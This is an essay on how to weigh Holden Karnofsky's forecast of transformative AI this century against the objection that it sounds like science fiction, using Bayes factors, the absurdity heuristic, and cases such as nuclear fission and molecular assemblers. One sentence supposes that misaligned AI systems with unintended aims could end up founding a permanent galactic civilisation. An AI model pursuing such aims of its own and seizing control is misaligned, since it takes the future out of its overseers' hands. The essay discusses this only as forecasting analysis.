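# Judging the case for transformative AI this century when the predicted future sounds like science fiction

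## The claim, the argument for it and the science fiction objection

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Some people argue that it will probably arrive before 2100 and could lead to conscious people made of software, an economy that doubles every year or faster, and settlements spreading through the galaxy. A common objection is that this is science fiction. It is hard to tell whether this objection is good judgement or a refusal to think, because the argument reaches an incredible conclusion through fairly ordinary steps.

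Holden Karnofsky made the case in 2021 in a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation he had helped start, and much of the research he drew on came from its staff. In his summary, *The "most important century" blog post series*, he admits that the thesis has "a wacky, sci-fi feel" and is very far from where he expected to end up. His personal stake in the subject has grown since then. According to the introduction to 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025 and is married to one of its co-founders, which gives him a large financial stake.

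### What "transformative" means

The foundation began using the term in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* offers a rough definition and a detailed one. Roughly, transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In detail, any of the following would do:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
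- AI that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or behind more than half of all wages, at about the cost of hiring people.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its centre that drives such a transition by itself.

None of this requires a machine to be conscious, or to be good at everything.

Readers kept underestimating how large a change "transformative AI" refers to. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser partly blames talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than the changes that followed the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. A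 hugely profitable AI industry would fall well short of a change that large.

The definition is still loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a comparison of the definitions in use, argues that it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to bring about change comparable to the industrial revolution. The objection has some merit, because the world economy grew proportionally more in the eighty years after 1940 than in the eighty years after 1760, and computers contributed to that growth. Someone could therefore argue that transformative software arrived decades ago. Nobody who makes the forecast means this, but the wording doesn't clearly rule it out, and a forecast with vague terms is hard to score.

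In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky focuses on something narrower, AI that could take over essentially all the work people now do to advance science and technology. He calls this a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, or PASTA. It could be one system or a large collection of them. PASTA is a lower bar than artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, because it could be useless outside research and still change the world. The definition is at least testable, since someone in 2100 could check whether science still needed human scientists. But it doesn't specify how much faster science would then advance, and much of the argument depends on that.

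### The argument and its numbers

The argument relies on a feedback loop from economic history. According to Karnofsky, for most of the past, more resources led to more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas produced more resources. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, because growing wealth began to make people richer without increasing their number. PASTA would restore the loop, since anyone with money could turn it into more researchers by copying software, and some of those researchers could work on making the copies cheaper and better. In standard growth models, fully automated innovation sends productivity to infinity within the century, which in practice means that growth continues until it reaches some physical limit.

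Centuries of technological progress could then happen in a short time. Karnofsky's main example is "digital people", conscious minds in software that live in virtual environments and can run at different speeds or copy themselves. Such a civilisation could spread across the galaxy and last for billions of years, and its founders might be able to fix its values permanently. Those founders might be "misaligned" AI systems, meaning systems with aims of their own that people never intended.

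For the timing, Karnofsky relies most on Bio Anchors, a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train an AI model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks that humans do, and when someone could afford it. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky uses this and other evidence to estimate that the probability of transformative AI is more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He then takes two more steps to get from the arrival of the technology to the claim that this is the most important century.

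| Step | Probability, given the step before | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives by 2100 | about 2/3 | about 67% |
| Soon afterwards, humans as we know them are no longer the main force in world events | at least 1/2 | about 33% |
| Whatever is now the main force can create a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation for billions of years | at least 1/2 | about 17% |

Multiplying these gives 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6, or about 17%. Karnofsky puts the probability at 15–30% for this being the most important century "in one sense or another", which roughly covers the last two rows. Because he says "at least" for both of the later steps, 17% is a minimum for anyone who accepts the two-thirds estimate.

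People who dismiss the argument often miss how modest that last figure is. A critic who thinks there is an 80% chance that the galactic part is wrong does not disagree with him. He is confident only about the claim in the top row, which is the least exotic of the three.

The numbers are less certain than they look in a table. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI in the way the method assumes, and he uses it to identify which probabilities would be hard to defend. He could sympathise with anything from 10% to 50% for 2036, 25% to 75% for 2060, and one third to 90% for 2100. Multiplying the 2100 range by the same two steps, at one half each, gives about 8% to a little over 22%.

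He also explains how he reached 50% for 2060. He would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by then, and on most topics he turns mild surprise into a probability of 60–65%. He lowered the figure here because he accepts that a claim this strange carries some burden of proof, so a reader who cuts his 50% again for strangeness counts the strangeness twice. His figure for 2100 is also on the cautious side compared with his main source. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists Cotra's best guess for that date as 80%, with 60% as the conservative estimate and 90% as the aggressive one.

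All of this dates from 2021, and the field has advanced a lot since. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* said AI systems could often complete very large programming tasks when the results were easy to check. It put the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says Cotra's central date, in the 2050s, "no longer seems plausible" and that the dates now under discussion range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

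### Three claims that the objection runs together

People who say "that's science fiction" are usually objecting to three claims at once, about what is possible, when it will happen and what it will lead to. Someone can accept any of these claims and doubt the next, and they need quite different evidence.

The easiest part of the claim to defend is that transformative AI is possible. Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, points out that human brains are numerous and do not seem to need rare materials, so it should be possible at some point to reproduce the key parts of what they do. Anyone who thinks this will never happen has to explain what is so special about brains, or why technical progress will stop first. But this is no argument against someone who expects it to take 500 years.

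The published probabilities are about timing, and a sceptic can dispute them without believing anything odd. A sceptic could hold that current AI has deep limits, that real reasoning needs many more scientific breakthroughs, and that a two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100 is therefore much too high. This is an ordinary disagreement about the pace of a technology, and it doesn't require calling the prediction absurd.

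The claim about consequences has the least support of the three. Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, the collected edition of the posts, includes two appendices that Karnofsky labels as weak points. One concerns how completely research must be automated before growth explodes. If a few steps still need people, those steps may limit the speed of the rest. Automation could also rise from 90% of research to 99% over many years at fairly familiar growth rates, in which case PASTA would arrive without explosive growth. The other weak point is "lock-in", the idea that a future civilisation could fix its values for billions of years. Karnofsky calls this one of the less developed parts of the series and says he is far from confident in it, though he thinks most of the thesis would hold without it.

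So most of the strangeness is in the predicted consequences, where Karnofsky is least confident. Disbelief at the idea of galactic settlements is very weak evidence about whether machines will be doing scientific research in 2070.

### The objection as its target felt it

Karnofsky takes the objection seriously. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he reports that the "wildness" of these claims was probably the biggest single reason he doubted them for many years. He imagines a reader thinking that the odds of living at such a significant time seem infinitesimal, and that the odds of Karnofsky having delusions of grandeur seem far higher.

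He also tries to define the reaction. Somebody makes a claim and the listener can't find a concrete flaw in it, but a simple and relevant way of looking at the matter makes the claim very unlikely. His example is the founder who says "My startup is going to be the next Google". A listener can doubt this without understanding the business plan, because there are a great many startups, nearly all of them end up nothing like Google, and plenty of their founders believed otherwise.

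The same move takes several forms when applied to AI. Very few centuries can be the most important one. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two hundred years and has never started to double annually. AI researchers have promised too much before. People of every persuasion have claimed that their own cause matters more than anything else, and most of them must be wrong. An objector can make any of these points without winning an argument about computing power. Someone who knows how many clever cases for incredible conclusions have failed can reasonably suspect an error in a new one, even if they can't find it. In this strongest form, the objection deserves a better reply than an accusation of closed-mindedness.

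Karnofsky replies in part that the alternatives are strange too. If expansion through the galaxy begins in 500 years, or even in 100,000 years after several collapses of civilisation, the delay is too small to see on a timeline of the galaxy's history, and people alive today would still be among the earliest of an enormous number of people. If expansion never happens, something must prevent it, such as a hard limit on technology, human extinction or aliens in hiding. He thinks these possibilities together are more likely than not, but he would find it odd to call them overwhelmingly likely.

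This argument works well against anyone who thinks we cannot be living at an unusual time, but it gives much less support to the disputed claim about transformative AI arriving this century. Someone who expects transformative AI to take 500 years can accept the whole argument and still deny that anyone alive today will see it.

### What it would mean to judge the case accurately

A person's credence in a claim is how probable they take it to be, as a number from 0 to 1. Cold Takes' *Bayesian Mindset* describes the standard way to find yours, which uses an imaginary ticket that pays $100 if the claim comes true and nothing otherwise. The most you would pay for the ticket and the least you would sell it for, each divided by 100, are the low and high ends of your credence. Karnofsky tries this on the claim that fully self-driving cars will be on sale by 2030. He would never pay $80 for that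 ticket or sell it for $20, so his credence is somewhere between 20% and 80%, and 50% is a tolerable first guess. The test is harder to apply to transformative AI by 2100, because the buyer will probably be dead by then and money no longer matters in some of the predicted futures. It still turns a vague feeling into a number that other people can dispute.

Credences should move when evidence arrives. The credence someone holds before considering a given body of evidence is their prior. The Bayes factor of the evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

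odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

A reader who starts at 20% for transformative AI this century has odds of 1 to 4. If the reader then sees evidence that is eight times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, the odds become 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, and the new credence is two thirds, the same as Karnofsky's. Another reader who starts at 1 in 1,000, sees the same evidence and agrees about its strength ends at about 0.8%. Both readers have done the arithmetic correctly. When two people read the same case and reach very different numbers, the difference often comes from where they started, and how to choose a starting point is a large subject of its own.

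The usual test of someone's credences is calibration. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* gives the example of a person whose predictions at 30% confidence come true about 30% of the time. Karnofsky notes that most people start out badly overconfident but improve fairly quickly with training. However, calibration describes a set of many predictions, so a single outcome, such as whether transformative AI arrives this century, can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated.

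If 2100 arrives without transformative AI, that will be only weak evidence against a forecaster who gave it a two-thirds chance, because events with a one-in-three chance happen often. A rival who said 1% would have given that outcome a probability of 99%, compared with the first forecaster's 33%, so the result would favour the rival by a factor of three. If transformative AI does arrive, the result will favour the first forecaster by a factor of about 67. Someone who calls the forecast absurd therefore runs the larger risk of looking foolish, but that by itself is no reason to think they are wrong.

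People who have to judge the argument now can't wait to see how the century turns out. Judging it accurately therefore has to mean holding a credence that today's evidence supports well, whatever happens later, and a lucky guess at yes or no doesn't qualify. Some errors are visible in advance. It is inconsistent to think transformative AI more likely by 2060 than by 2100, or to think a galactic civilisation more likely than the AI that is supposed to produce it. Someone whose probability would stay the same whatever AI systems did next is not responding to evidence. If the evidence is thin, it may support only a range, and a single figure would be too precise.

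A good forecasting record on other questions helps, though it is unclear how much. Karnofsky says this forecast differs from a weather or election forecast because it looks decades ahead, cannot be compared with similar past forecasts, and concerns a world unlike any that people have data on. An election forecaster finds out within months whether the method worked and can fix it before the next election.

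## What it is worth as evidence that a prediction sounds absurd

A forecast about 2100 can't be checked against a record of similar forecasts, so people tend to judge it by how it sounds. The absurdity heuristic is the habit of treating a claim as improbable because it is unlike what we are used to. It takes about a second, requires no knowledge of the subject, and is usually right.

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of AI, criticized the habit of dismissing claims because they sound absurd. He treats it as the reverse of the representativeness heuristic, the habit of thinking something probable because it resembles a typical case. His examples of what triggers it are an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, dead people coming back to life and machines thinking. Of these, only the idea of machines thinking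 no longer deserves to be dismissed as absurd.

He also suspects that people react more strongly when a claim would justify a plan or might be a trick. They would find it odd if a man said he saw a little blue man yesterday, but alarming if he said he would jump off a cliff because a little blue man would catch him. Forecasts of transformative AI usually come with requests for money, laws or changes of career, so they probably provoke a stronger reaction too. Some extra suspicion is fair, since people who want something have a reason to exaggerate, but the size of the request doesn't affect whether the technology will work.

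### When the heuristic fails

Yudkowsky describes three conditions under which dismissing what sounds absurd goes from a useful shortcut to a bias. The first is when known laws should override appearances. Most things fall when you let go of them, but anyone who understands why can calculate that a helium balloon will rise, and should trust the calculation. In 1913 prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud, citing as "absurd" his statement that people would soon be able to send the human voice across the Atlantic, which engineers did in 1915.

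The second, more general condition is that people ignore abstract evidence because the conclusion looks wrong. Yudkowsky's example is research suggesting that extra spending on medicine does no good on balance, which people reject because it seems obvious to them that medicine cures.

The third condition is that the surface features of the world change over the period of the forecast, which makes resemblance to the present a poor guide. Yudkowsky thinks such change is normal over fifty years. This condition matters most for a claim about 2100, but he gives it the least support. Much of daily life looks the way it did fifty years ago, and a commenter on his post points out that nobody has done enough research on which features last, and for how long, to justify such a strong claim.

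He concludes from this that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic has done worse than "maximum entropy", which means spreading probability evenly over the possible answers, such as 50% each for yes and no. He says people who called predictions absurd would have done better to admit that they didn't know.

This claim is too strong because it rests on things that looked absurd and then happened. Anyone who looks only at those will conclude that the heuristic of doubting absurd-sounding predictions always fails. The predictions that sounded absurd and came to nothing are mostly forgotten. Another commenter makes this objection and doubts that the heuristic would look so bad if someone checked it against every prediction made in 1900.

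A third commenter rescues part of the claim with a point about scoring. Suppose that "absurd" means a probability of 1%, and that a forecaster who calls things absurd is right nine times in ten. That sounds like a good record, but the forecaster has done badly. Take ten such predictions, one of which comes true, and multiply together the probabilities that a forecaster gave to the ten actual outcomes:

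| Probability given to each prediction | Probability given to the actual outcomes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 0.91% |
| 50% | 0.098% |

The forecaster who said 10% gave the actual results about four times as much probability as the one who said 1%. The 1% forecaster gave a tenth as much probability to the one prediction that came true, and only a little over twice as much to the other nine all failing.

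However, the person who said 1% still beats the one who said "I don't know" by a factor of about nine. The person who said "I don't know" would win only if at least about 15% of the predictions people call absurd came true, or about 5% if "absurd" means a one-in-a-million chance. Nobody has counted how many did. It seems unlikely that the share is as high as 15% overall, though it could be among predictions that also had a serious argument behind them.

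Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "absurd", as one commenter later noticed. The word can mean that a claim lacks surface plausibility, or that its probability is below one in a hundred or one in a thousand. Lack of surface plausibility is some evidence against a claim, but it can't by itself justify a probability of one in a thousand for something decades away. People who call transformative AI absurd often move from the first meaning to the second without giving an argument.

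### Every argument stops somewhere

We can't give up the heuristic altogether either. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ran into this problem after he made fun of Neom, a Saudi plan that included a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. A reader asked whether he was just relying on absurdity. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, he admits that he was and tries to work out what a proper argument would look like.

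Suppose he calculated that the building would cost ten times its budget. He would be assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could look up Saudi construction costs, but then he would be assuming that the country isn't hiding some amazing construction technology, only because the alternative seems absurd. More research would let him check more of his assumptions, but he would always have to stop at one he hadn't checked. People need to question some of their assumptions to avoid being closed-minded, but they would never finish if they tried to question them all.

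Both sides of the argument about AI reject some claims because they sound absurd. Someone who expects transformative AI this century will, if pressed, find it absurd that a brain should contain something no machine can ever reproduce, while someone who doubts it will find it absurd that the world economy could double every year. It is useful to ask whether either of them rejected the claim before examining it enough.

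Alexander offers parts of what he calls a "mediocre answer". He suggests making predictions and scoring them. If the things you give a 1% chance happen a third of the time, you are ending your investigations too early. He also suggests looking again when someone you trust gives you contrary facts, and occasionally investigating something thoroughly even if you are already sure of it, so that somebody catches the false certainties. These are sensible habits, but scoring works only on questions that resolve within a few years, and someone could be very good at those and still have a poor sense of what is absurd for 2070.

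Alexander's last suggestion is to ask why the claim came up. If you wonder for no reason whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, you can dismiss the idea without thinking. Neom deserves a little more thought because a government proposed to spend $500 billion on it, and anyone who calls it absurd has to explain why the government did so. His explanation is that the ruler is a megalomaniac whom people are afraid to contradict. He concedes that this is very close to a style of argument he hates, dismissing a belief by describing the motives of the people who hold it.

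Anyone who dismisses transformative AI needs a similar explanation of why so many people take it seriously. The most common explanation is that they got the idea from science fiction.

### Whether it counts against an idea that fiction had it first

A blog post called *Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument* gives an argument for that suspicion. The post is about "x-risk", the danger that AI destroys humanity or its future, but the reasoning applies to any dramatic prediction. Bad ideas usually disappear before most people hear of them unless they make a good story, whereas good ideas can spread without one. So among the ideas people have heard of, those that appear in fiction will be worse on average, even if novelists are no worse than anyone else at choosing ideas.

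In a made-up example, there are 100 good ideas and 100 bad ones, and half of each group appears in fiction. The public hears about all the good ideas, but only about the bad ones that appear in fiction, so it hears about 150 ideas, 100 of them good. Of those 150, 100 appear in fiction, and only 50 of these are good. Learning that one of the 150 appears in fiction therefore lowers its chance of being good from two thirds to a half.

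The example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because plenty of bad ideas reach the public through press releases and politicians. The argument also works best for someone who knows nothing about an idea except that they have heard of it. A reader who has followed Karnofsky's case knows that it reached them through growth models and estimates of computing power, and can examine those. As one commenter replies, heuristics like this help people decide whether a subject deserves their attention, but people should mostly set them aside once they have looked at the technical arguments.

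Another commenter notes that the effect depends on how often ideas from fiction have come true. If writers pick ideas because they look cool, and looking cool has nothing to do with coming true, then an idea's appearance in a novel is no evidence either way. Novels also influence what engineers try to build, which makes fiction's record harder to interpret.

The science fiction scholar Gary Westfahl finds that most of the genre's predictions about our era were wildly inaccurate, and blames seven recurring fallacies. He suggests that the fallacies could be used to reject current predictions, and that predictions radically different from the rejected ones would probably be correct. That last step doesn't follow, because a prediction can avoid one error and still be wrong in many other ways. Westfahl also drew his fallacies from a survey of failed predictions, which is Yudkowsky's mistake in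 reverse. To find out how often such predictions come true, someone has to collect them before knowing the results.

A reader needs to compare the share of real developments that would have sounded like science fiction beforehand with the share of failed predictions that did. The first share divided by the second is the Bayes factor. If the shares were 80% and 95%, for illustration, the factor would be 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84, and a reader who initially gave the prediction a 20% chance would lower that to about 17%. The table adds two other invented cases for the same reader.

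| Real developments that sounded like science fiction | Failed predictions that did | Bayes factor | A credence of 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 17% |
| 20% | 95% | 0.21 | 5% |
| 100% | 95% | 1.05 | 21% |

The objection feels strong because people notice that most failed predictions of this kind (the 95% in the table) sound like science fiction. They rarely ask how many correct predictions also sound that way, though that share, in the other column, determines the result. The second row might suit predictions about the next two or three years, when most real changes are dull. The first row seems closer for predictions over eighty years, though nobody has measured this.

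The third row is a literal reading of a maxim by Christine Peterson, then president of the Foresight Nanotech Institute, which promotes molecular nanotechnology. She said that a picture of the long-term future that looks like science fiction "might be wrong", but "if it doesn't look like science fiction, it's definitely wrong." Gizmodo's *Future Scenarios that Don't Look Like SciFi Are Wrong* repeats the maxim from a *Washington Post* article by Joel Achenbach.

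Peterson's maxim gives almost no support to any particular strange future, though people often quote it as if it did. According to Peterson, a correct picture of the distant future has to sound strange, but nearly every wrong picture sounds strange too, so strangeness doesn't help us identify the correct one. The maxim does rule out the assumption that 2100 will be much like today with somewhat better technology. But it applies to pictures of a whole future, and a single prediction can be both dull and correct. Peterson also doesn't say how far away "long-term" is.

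Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that science fiction authors "aren't prophets, but they also aren't anti-prophets". Fiction depicted heavier-than-air flight and journeys to the moon before anyone managed either, and it also depicted many other things. They advise readers to ignore fiction in nearly all cases and study the technology. They accept that "nothing ever happens" is an excellent rule most of the time, but say its failures include some of the most important moments in history.

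That is a good answer to someone who rejects the idea because it was in a film. Their further claim, that the future will certainly become weird and "the question is when", leaves the date open, as Karnofsky's reply about the galaxy does.

### Wells, Rutherford and Szilard

People who think that experts dismiss the future too easily often cite nuclear energy, but the full history supports their view less well than the short version does.

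In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), a scientist learns to release the energy of the atom in 1933, atomic engines reach industry in 1953, and a world war with atomic bombs follows in 1956. Wells took his physics from *The Interpretation of Radium*, by the chemist Frederick Soddy, and dedicated the novel to that book.

Later that year a New Zealand reporter asked Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, about the novel. In the Herald's *Radio Activity*, Rutherford called Wells's suggestion a dream of the future because nobody had found any evidence that people could change the rate at which radioactive atoms break down. Neither extreme heat nor extreme cold seemed to affect it. He knew the energy was there, and said that one pound of the gas that radium gives off would release energy at a rate of about 10,000 horsepower.

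In September 1933 Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The *New York Herald Tribune* ran the headline "Atom Powered World Absurd, Scientists Told", reproduced by Today in Science History. But the physics blog Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) calls the remark perfectly reasonable in context. Rutherford was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons from a new accelerator. A single reaction could release more energy than the proton had supplied, but so few protons caused a reaction that the process as a whole lost energy. His mistake was to dismiss every method when his reasons applied only to the proton beam.

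Rutherford may not have believed what he said. Backreaction cites the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and deliberately talked the idea down to delay it. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says he feared that atomic energy would be released before people had learned to live in peace. Such a motive is hard to prove, but it is a reason to be careful about treating famous quotations as a record of what experts thought.

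Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about the speech in London. He had read Wells's novel the year before and taken it as fiction. It occurred to him that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would sustain a chain reaction. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so the nucleus doesn't repel them as it repels protons, and Rutherford's objection didn't apply. In 1934 Szilard sent a copy of the novel to the chairman of the General Electric Company in Britain, with a letter saying that all this was moonshine, but that on industrial uses "the forecast of the writers may prove to be more accurate" than that of the scientists.

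Szilard was right, but at the time he had very little evidence. The historian Alex Wellerstein examined Szilard's 1934 patent on his blog, Restricted Data, and found it confused. Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved as he needed, he relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed, and one of his proposed reactions would have absorbed energy instead of releasing it. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable to dismiss the patent. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, conducted by Katja Grace, who was researching early attempts to prepare for predicted dangers, he calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" and sees no good reason why anyone in 1934 should have thought the idea workable.

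According to his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard himself gave up and wrote to the British Admiralty in December 1938 to withdraw the patent, because he couldn't make the process work. A few weeks later he heard that Otto Hahn in Germany had found that uranium breaks in two when it absorbs a neutron. He realised at once that the fragments should give off more neutrons, and what Wells had predicted suddenly seemed real to him.

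Enrico Fermi, who had thought of the same possibility, answered Szilard's call for secrecy with "Nuts!" When a colleague, Isidor Rabi, asked him to explain, Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium. In March 1939 he and Walter Zinn did the experiment at Columbia University and saw the neutrons in one afternoon. The United States had atomic bombs in July 1945, eleven years before the war in the novel.

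A low credence was therefore defensible in 1933 but not by the spring of 1939. The idea sounded just as much like Wells on both dates. The difference was a laboratory result, which someone judging the idea by how it sounded would have had no reason to notice.

Physical law was also a less reliable guide than it might seem. Yudkowsky writes that no event of the twentieth century, however absurd, violated the law of conservation of energy as physicists knew it in 1850. One of his commenters replies that nuclear reactions do violate the 1850 version, which Einstein's work on mass and energy later corrected.

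Wells admits in a 1921 preface that the misses in the story "far outnumber the hits". For example, its rulers respond to the war by coming to their senses and setting up a world government. He also says that he tended to date events too late, partly because he didn't want to shock sceptical readers, so by his account the absurdity heuristic made his timeline more conservative.

### The assemblers that did not arrive

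In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, which proposed machines called molecular assemblers. An assembler would be far too small to see and would have a computer and a robotic arm. It would build objects by putting molecules in place one at a time, and it could build copies of itself, so people would need to make only the first one. The Foresight Institute, which backs Drexler's ideas and which Peterson later led, says assemblers would give people digital control over the structure of matter and revolutionise fields from medicine to the military.

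The theoretical case looked respectable. *Nanotech engines of hyperbole*, a sceptical survey published in *Wired* seven years after the book, reports that computer simulations showed the designs to be stable. Chemists who doubted the idea conceded that the tiny bearings and gears would work if someone could push the atoms into place, but nobody knew how to do that. When Senator Al Gore asked Drexler at a hearing what to expect by 2010, Drexler answered that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave, but not how fast a research programme would advance.

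The chemist Richard Smalley thought that assemblers were physically impossible. *Scientific American* published his objections in 2001, and the *Drexler Smalley Debate* gives his names for them, "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". Roughly, a robotic arm is made of atoms, so its fingers would be too thick to work in so small a space, and the atoms it picked up would stick to them. Smalley also had a motive to object, because he worried that talk about dangerous nanomachines would reduce public support for the field. But his objections were about specific obstacles, so other chemists could examine them without first deciding whether Drexler's future sounded silly.

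Meanwhile a different kind of nanotechnology did well. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) describes a Foresight conference full of prestigious chemists, with a Nobel laureate as the main speaker, and asks whether the real science would leave Drexler behind. It did, and the United States put billions of dollars into research on very small structures and materials. Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built a molecular assembler.

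People who called Drexler's assemblers absurd in 1986 have been right so far, although many of them couldn't have said what was wrong with the design. In the early 1990s his proposal was in much the same position as Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction had been in 1934. Known physics seemed to allow it, but one essential step was missing, and nobody could say when or whether someone would find it. Hahn's discovery of fission supplied Szilard's missing step within five years, but nobody has yet found Drexler's. Both ideas sounded like science fiction, so people could not have used that to tell which missing step would soon be found.

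## Setting a starting probability

How strange a prediction sounds tells us little about whether it will come true, but anyone judging it still needs a starting probability, or prior. Karnofsky tries to get one from the reaction "that's too wild" by identifying the comparison behind it, such as a comparison with all the start-ups that never became Google. The prior then determines how strong the evidence must be. He finds several comparisons for transformative AI, and they give very different priors.

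Objectors often quote the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. It makes most sense in terms of Bayes factors. An extraordinary claim has a very low prior, and extraordinary evidence has a very high Bayes factor, meaning that it would hardly ever turn up if the claim were false. Such evidence can be mundane. If you shuffle a pack of cards and deal them out, the chance of getting that exact order was about 1 in 10^68, yet you can believe it after one look, because you would almost never mistake a different order for that one.

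The Bayes factor also can't be higher than 1 divided by the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is false. If one in a hundred false claims would still attract a case as persuasive as the one for transformative AI, that case has a Bayes factor of at most 100.

### One century out of many

The simplest starting point is to compare this century with all others. Humans have existed for somewhere between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on who counts as human, which is 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is about as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, and only one of them can be the most important. Karnofsky therefore puts the prior probability that it is this one between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The probability falls below 1 in 10 million if civilisation lasts for billions of years, as he thinks it might.

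His own estimates for the most important century multiply out to about 1 in 6. Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 has to move from odds of 1 to 999 to odds of 1 to 5:

Bayes factor needed = (1/5) ÷ (1/999) = 999/5 ≈ 200

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill makes the same objection with much bigger numbers, counting people instead of centuries. If humanity settled 0.1% of the stars in the galaxy, with as many people around each as on Earth, there would be about a trillion trillion people to come. The chance that we are among the million most influential would be one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance would still be 1 in 100 million, and raising it to 10% would take a Bayes factor of about 10 million.

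For comparison, he says that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and that people regard a factor of 100 as decisive. Multiplying the factors from five such trials would give 243, enough to meet Karnofsky's 200, but only if the trials were independent. The arguments for transformative AI are not independent, since much of the research came from one foundation and a mistake in one piece may be repeated in others.

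MacAskill calls the claim "fishy" as well as improbable. If you shuffle a pack of cards and then deal every suit in perfect order, you should suspect a bad shuffle, because that would explain the result much better than luck. Similarly, someone who concludes that they live at the most important time in history should suspect their reasoning, because people pay more attention to what is happening around them, and those who want action on a danger have a motive to exaggerate it. More than two thousand years ago, Li Si called his own time "the one moment in 10,000 ages" when he urged the ruler of Qin to unify China.

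MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, had already quantified that suspicion. He supposed that people in one of the past hundred centuries would have had evidence as strong as ours that they were living at the most influential time. Such evidence would then appear 1% of the time when the claim is false, so its Bayes factor is at most 100. A factor of 100 raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000, and Karnofsky's higher prior of 1 in 1,000 to about 9%.

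He thinks one century in a hundred is a conservative count, and mentions the birth of Christianity, the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution and the two world wars. If five centuries qualified, the factor would be 20, and a prior of 1 in 1,000 would rise to only 2%. However, a century qualifies only if the people living in it had a case as strong as today's that their own century would decide the whole future. It isn't obvious that any of them did, despite the great events they lived through.

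### Whether early centuries are more likely to matter

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, replied in the comments on the 2019 post. He agreed that nobody could meet such a high bar for evidence, but thought the prior was wrong. Some of the events that would make a century the most important, such as human extinction or the permanent fixing of a civilisation's values, can happen only once. If one happens early, it can't happen later, so the probability should be higher for earlier centuries.

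Ord treated each century as a trial with the same unknown chance of containing such an event. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, apparently without one, which gives the next century a chance of about 1 in 2,000. He then argued for counting people instead of centuries. About one in twenty of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so by that measure the coming century is equivalent to about a twentieth of human history so far, which raises the chance to about 5%. He prefers a slightly different starting assumption that halves both figures.

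| How someone sets the prior | Prior for this century | Bayes factor needed to reach 1 in 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for every century in billions of years | 1 in 10 million | about 2 million |
| Equal chance for each of 100,000 centuries | 1 in 100,000 | about 20,000 |
| Ord's method, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 | about 400 |
| Equal chance for each of 1,000 centuries | 1 in 1,000 | about 200 |
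| Ord's method, counting people | 1 in 20 | about 4 |

Readers who accept different rows of this table could still agree on all the facts about AI. Slightly more evidence than one ordinary randomised trial provides could persuade a reader who accepts the last row, but nothing anyone could write would persuade a reader who accepts the first.

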